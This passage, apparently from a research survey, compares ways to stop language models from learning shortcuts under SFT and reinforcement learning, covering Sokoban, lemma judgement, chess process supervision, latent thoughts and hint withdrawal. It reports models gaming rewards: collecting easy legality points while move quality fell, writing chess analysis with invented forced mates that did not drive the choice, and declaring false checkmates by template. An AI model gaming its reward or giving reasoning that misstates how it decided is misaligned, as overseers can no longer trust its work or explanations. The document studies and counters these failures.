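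The experiment is also better evidence that reinforcement learning preserved a skill than that it removed a shortcut. The training rule never changed, so a model lost no reward by always counting a jack as 10. When Chu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a model that had already had too much SFT, the model did not recover and kept using the training rule whatever the prompt said. Reinforcement learning also failed without any SFT, because the original model's responses rambled so much that the verifier could reward almost none of them.

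Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the collapse under SFT but attributed it to the training prompts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In the Sokoban test, the prompt renamed the commands, for example from "up", "down", "left" and "right" to the numbers 1 to 4.

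They also built a "fake" version of the test, in which the prompt asked for the new commands but the program accepted only the old ones. A model could succeed only by ignoring the prompt, so the score directly measures use of the shortcut. Each cell below gives the percentage of puzzles solved by the Qwen model, then by the Llama model.

| Training | Original commands | Numbered commands | Fake version |
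|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98 / 92 | 0 / 0 | 93 / 90 |
| SFT on answers, varied commands | 91 / 91 | 89 / 91 | 0 / 0 |
| SFT on written reasoning | 100 / 99 | 80 / 43 | 3 / 32 |
| SFT on written reasoning, varied commands | 100 / 99 | 98 / 95 | 0 / 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90 / 43 | 69 / 28 | 0 / 0 |

After SFT on answers, both models could still solve the puzzles but kept using the old commands. The reinforcement learning runs show no sign of this habit, but they began with ten steps of SFT on written reasoning. Reinforcement learning may have removed the habit, or those few steps may never have created it.

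Much of the advantage that Chu and colleagues found for reinforcement learning may therefore come from the SFT data. When the data included written reasoning, SFT did better than reinforcement learning on the numbered commands, even when the training commands never varied. But that reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that had itself been trained with reinforcement learning on each task, which weakens the result. The Llama run did badly even on the original puzzles, so it may not be a fair test of the method.

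Reinforcement learning sometimes improves performance on tasks outside the training data when supervised fine-tuning (SFT) doesn't. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model learned to find counterexamples to mathematical statements. Its accuracy on GSM8K, which was not in the training data, was 83% for the base model, 82% after SFT and 88% after RLVR. The base model already formatted its GSM8K answers properly, so better formatting probably doesn't explain the gain. Without results on altered GSM8K problems, it is hard to say whether the model gave up any shortcut.

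### Making the shortcut fail in training

One way to stop a shortcut from working is to change the training data, as Lin and colleagues did in the Sokoban experiment. For each training example, they replaced the four commands with random words and stated each word's meaning in the prompt, so the model could no longer succeed with a fixed set of commands.

Varying the commands in training made the models robust to new commands but not to other changes. On a larger grid, the Qwen model trained only on answers solved 64% of puzzles when its training commands were fixed and 53% when they were varied. In the card game, varying the value of the face cards in training raised its success from 25% to 70% in tests where those cards were worth 7, but only from 7% to 9% where they were worth 12. The original training cards never counted for more than 10, so the model may have read the new rule correctly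 and then failed at the unfamiliar arithmetic.

In *Reliable Use of Lemmas via Eligibility Reasoning and Section-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested altered problems in RLVR itself. Their models had to judge whether a lemma, a result that a proof can build on, would help prove a given statement. One shortcut is to accept any lemma that resembles the statement. To discourage this, the researchers made small edits to statements so that the lemma's assumptions no longer held. An edit might remove the condition that a function is continuous when the lemma requires continuity.

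The RULES method has the model write two checks of a lemma, one on whether its assumptions hold and one on whether its conclusion is useful. The lemma passes only if both answers are yes. If the first check is right but the final verdict is wrong, the mistake must be in the second check, so training penalises only that part of the response rather than every token, which ordinary GRPO would penalise.

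The table gives Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's results as percentages. The ordinary score is the average of four tests drawn from the same sources as the training data.

| Training | Ordinary lemma tests | Altered problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8 | 71.9 |
| GRPO on the final verdict | 78.7 | 81.2 |
| RULES | 87.0 | 87.8 |
| RULES without altered problems | 89.4 | 19.1 |

When trained without altered problems, the model became far worse at rejecting inapplicable lemmas than it had been before this training. Its scores on ordinary problems did not reveal the decline, and were slightly higher than those of the robust version. This is one of the clearest cases of RLVR amplifying a shortcut, and changing the training data was enough to reverse it.

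The right answer to every altered problem is no, so a model could also do well by rejecting more lemmas. That can't be the whole explanation, because the right answer on the ordinary tests is sometimes yes and sometimes no, and RULES lowered scores there by only 2.4 points.

Ordinary GRPO raised accuracy on altered problems for two of the four models in the study and lowered it for the other two. Accuracy rose from 24.0% to 35.6% for DeepMath-1.5B and by 9.3 points for the Qwen model. It fell from 47.6% to 46.8% for OLMo-2-7B and from 89.2% to 80.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, although both of these models improved on every ordinary test. With RULES, all four models scored higher on the altered problems than they had before training.

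The altered test problems came from a new source but used the same kind of edit as the training problems. Results on other kinds of alteration were much weaker. On MATH-Perturb, a benchmark of modified mathematics problems, the Qwen model's score rose from 59.5% to 62.4% on simple changes and from 33.7% to 35.1% on hard ones. On inequality problems, its score fell from 55% to 53%. Xu and colleagues suggest that a stricter model misses answers that other models reach by luck, but they didn't test this.

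Good altered problems also take work to produce, and filtering out faulty ones does not always help. When the researchers removed problems that a language model and human checkers judged faulty, accuracy on the altered test fell from 87.8% to 74.3%. They suspect strict filtering left too narrow a range of examples.

### Rewarding the steps that a shortcut skips

Another approach is to keep the same problems but reward more than the final answer. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, tried this in chess, where an engine can check the claims in a model's reasoning. They first trained their models on 10,000 synthetic analyses to write in a fixed layout. For each candidate move, the model lists any capture or check, a likely continuation and an estimated chance of winning. It then chooses a move.

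One version of GRPO rewarded only the format and the chosen move. The other, called verifiable process supervision, added a reasoning reward,

reasoning reward = Σ w_k · r_k

where r_k is a score from 0 to 1 for claims of type *k*, and the weights w_k add up to one. During training, the weights shift towards the types of claim that the model still gets wrong. One component rewards consistency, meaning that the chosen move is the one to which the model gave the highest chance of winning.

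Each cell gives the result for Qwen3-8B, then for R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

| Measure | After SFT | GRPO on the move | GRPO with reasoning reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the best move | 21.2% / 21.5% | 53.4% / 54.1% | 53.6% / 54.5% |
| Average error in chance of winning (points) | 31.0 / 34.6 | 45.2 / 73.2 | 21.8 / 28.6 |
| Chooses its own top-rated move | 96.1% / 97.8% | 72.1% / 31.2% | 97.8% / 98.5% |

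Rewarding only the move more than doubled accuracy but made the written analysis worse. In several examples, the model picked a move that gave check and then claimed a forced mate that did not exist, using nearly the same text for each candidate move. Choosing checks probably works fairly often on the training positions, which are tactical puzzles. Part of the increase in average error may come from estimates the model left out, because each missing estimate adds a 100-point penalty.

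To test whether the models used their analysis, Kim and colleagues altered it and checked whether the final move changed. Replacing the move named in the conclusion changed the final move in 57.8% of cases under the ordinary reward and 83.6% under process supervision. Switching which candidate move had the highest chance of winning changed it in 41.5% and 93.6% of cases, respectively.

This measures dependence on the written steps directly, instead of inferring it from accuracy. But the consistency reward trains almost exactly the behaviour the second alteration tests, so a large effect there is unsurprising. The model trained only on moves also often gave every candidate nearly the same chance of winning, or gave no figure, which left the researchers little to alter. Even a model that bases its choice on those chances might estimate them by a shortcut.

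The benefit did not extend to changes in the prompt. When the researchers removed the reminders about chess rules, accuracy fell by 2.0 points under process supervision and 1.4 under the ordinary reward. When they allowed free-form reasoning, it fell by 4.8 and 4.1 points. The paper describes the losses as smaller under process supervision, but they were larger in both cases.

Process supervision added only about 3% to the time per training step when the engine's evaluations were computed in advance. The larger drawback is that it needs a reliable source of truth for each type of claim. Simple arithmetic also has such a source. Qwen3-0.6B reached about 76% accuracy on GSM8K with or without process supervision, but 90.5% of its arithmetic steps were correct with it, compared with 65.8% without it.

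Accuracy can also improve without the model relying more on its intermediate steps. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to play chess using latent thoughts, internal vectors that take the place of written reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised the share of legal moves from 48% to 61%. Replacing the thoughts with noise or with one fixed vector made no detectable difference before or after this training, so the gain did not come from their content.

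In the same work, reinforcement learning removed a bad habit. After SFT, the model that reasoned in words falsely declared checkmate in 28 of 100 positions, often with nearly identical explanations for unrelated boards. After reinforcement learning, it never did so. In the version with latent thoughts, the number fell from 19 to zero. The reward gave every false claim of checkmate the lowest possible score, and habits that are always penalized are the easiest for training to remove, though Kshirsagar presents the improvement as a side effect.

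The design of that reward mattered. An earlier version added together separate points for legality and quality, and the model collected the easy points for legality while its moves got worse. The final version gave any illegal move the lowest score and judged quality only for legal moves.

### Withdrawing hints during training

Some shortcuts come from the training method itself. When a problem is so hard that every rollout fails, adding part of the solution to the prompt as a hint can produce some successes, but the model may come to depend on such hints. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this in *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* by gradually withdrawing the hints.

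A stronger language model first splits each reference solution into steps and rates how new, difficult and important each step is. The hardest problems start with the most hints, and easier ones start with fewer or none. Each time a problem has appeared a set number of times, the program removes its least valuable remaining hint, until the model being trained has to solve the problem without hints.

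The researchers trained Nemotron-1.5B and tested it without hints on six mathematics benchmarks. Its average score was 55.5% before training, 60.8% after training with fixed hints and 62.6% after training with gradually withdrawn hints. Withdrawing the hints led to higher scores than keeping them fixed on all six benchmarks, by 0.9 to 2.4 points.

Fang and colleagues attribute the difference to reliance on hints, but they inferred this from accuracy. A better test would compare each model's scores on the same problems with and without hints. The model trained with fixed hints still gained 5.3 points on problems that had none, so it can't have depended on them very heavily. Withdrawing the hints may also have helped by keeping the training problems challenging as the model improved.

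The choice of hints made a bigger difference than withdrawing them. Giving the first half of the solution instead of the most valuable steps lowered the average to 56.5%, barely above the starting score. The method needs worked solutions and a stronger model to rate the steps. The benchmarks contained no deliberately altered problems, so they can't show whether the model became less sensitive to surface features.

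### Comparing the interventions

Preventing a shortcut is easier to demonstrate than removing one. Most of these experiments compare training runs with and without the intervention, so a difference may show only that the intervention kept the model from learning the shortcut. The experiments on false checkmates and lemma judgements are better evidence of removal because they include scores for the same model before training.

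The table also includes four remedies from earlier experiments. Where an arrow joins two figures in the evidence, the first is the result without the intervention and the second is the result with it. For the false checkmates, the two figures are from before and after training.

| What changes | Shortcut it targets | Evidence | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands vary in training (Lin and colleagues) | Using the old commands whatever the prompt says | Puzzles solved with numbered commands: 0% → 89% for Qwen | SFT only, and no help on larger puzzles |
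| Altered problems in training (Xu and colleagues) | Accepting a lemma that looks familiar | Accuracy on altered problems: 19.1% → 87.8% | Little gain on other kinds of alteration |
| Reward for checkable claims (Kim and colleagues) | Choosing a move without using the analysis | Choices that change with the stated chances: 41.5% → 93.6% | Needs a source of truth for each type of claim |
| Lowest score for illegal moves and false claims (Kshirsagar) | Declaring checkmate by template | False claims in 100 positions: 28 → 0 | One base model and one task |
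| Gradual withdrawal of hints (Fang and colleagues) | Depending on hints | Average score: 60.8% → 62.6% | No direct measure of dependence |
| Reward for the whole sequence (Alam and Rastogi) | Guessing the final number | Correct schedules: 34% → 72% | The method behind the answer is still unclear |
| Verifier that renames the trains (Helff and colleagues) | Listing trains instead of finding a rule | Gap between verifier scores: about 3.5 → near 0, out of 10 | One run of each kind, on one model |
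| Penalty for needless tool calls (Yang and colleagues) | Searching because of a tag | Needless searches: up to 40.1% → at most 0.3% | Depends on a judge that makes errors |
| More credit for tokens that depend on the video (Liang and colleagues) | Answering from the text alone | Average score: 65.5% → 68.7%, with fewer outdated answers on altered videos | No tests on models above 8 billion parameters |
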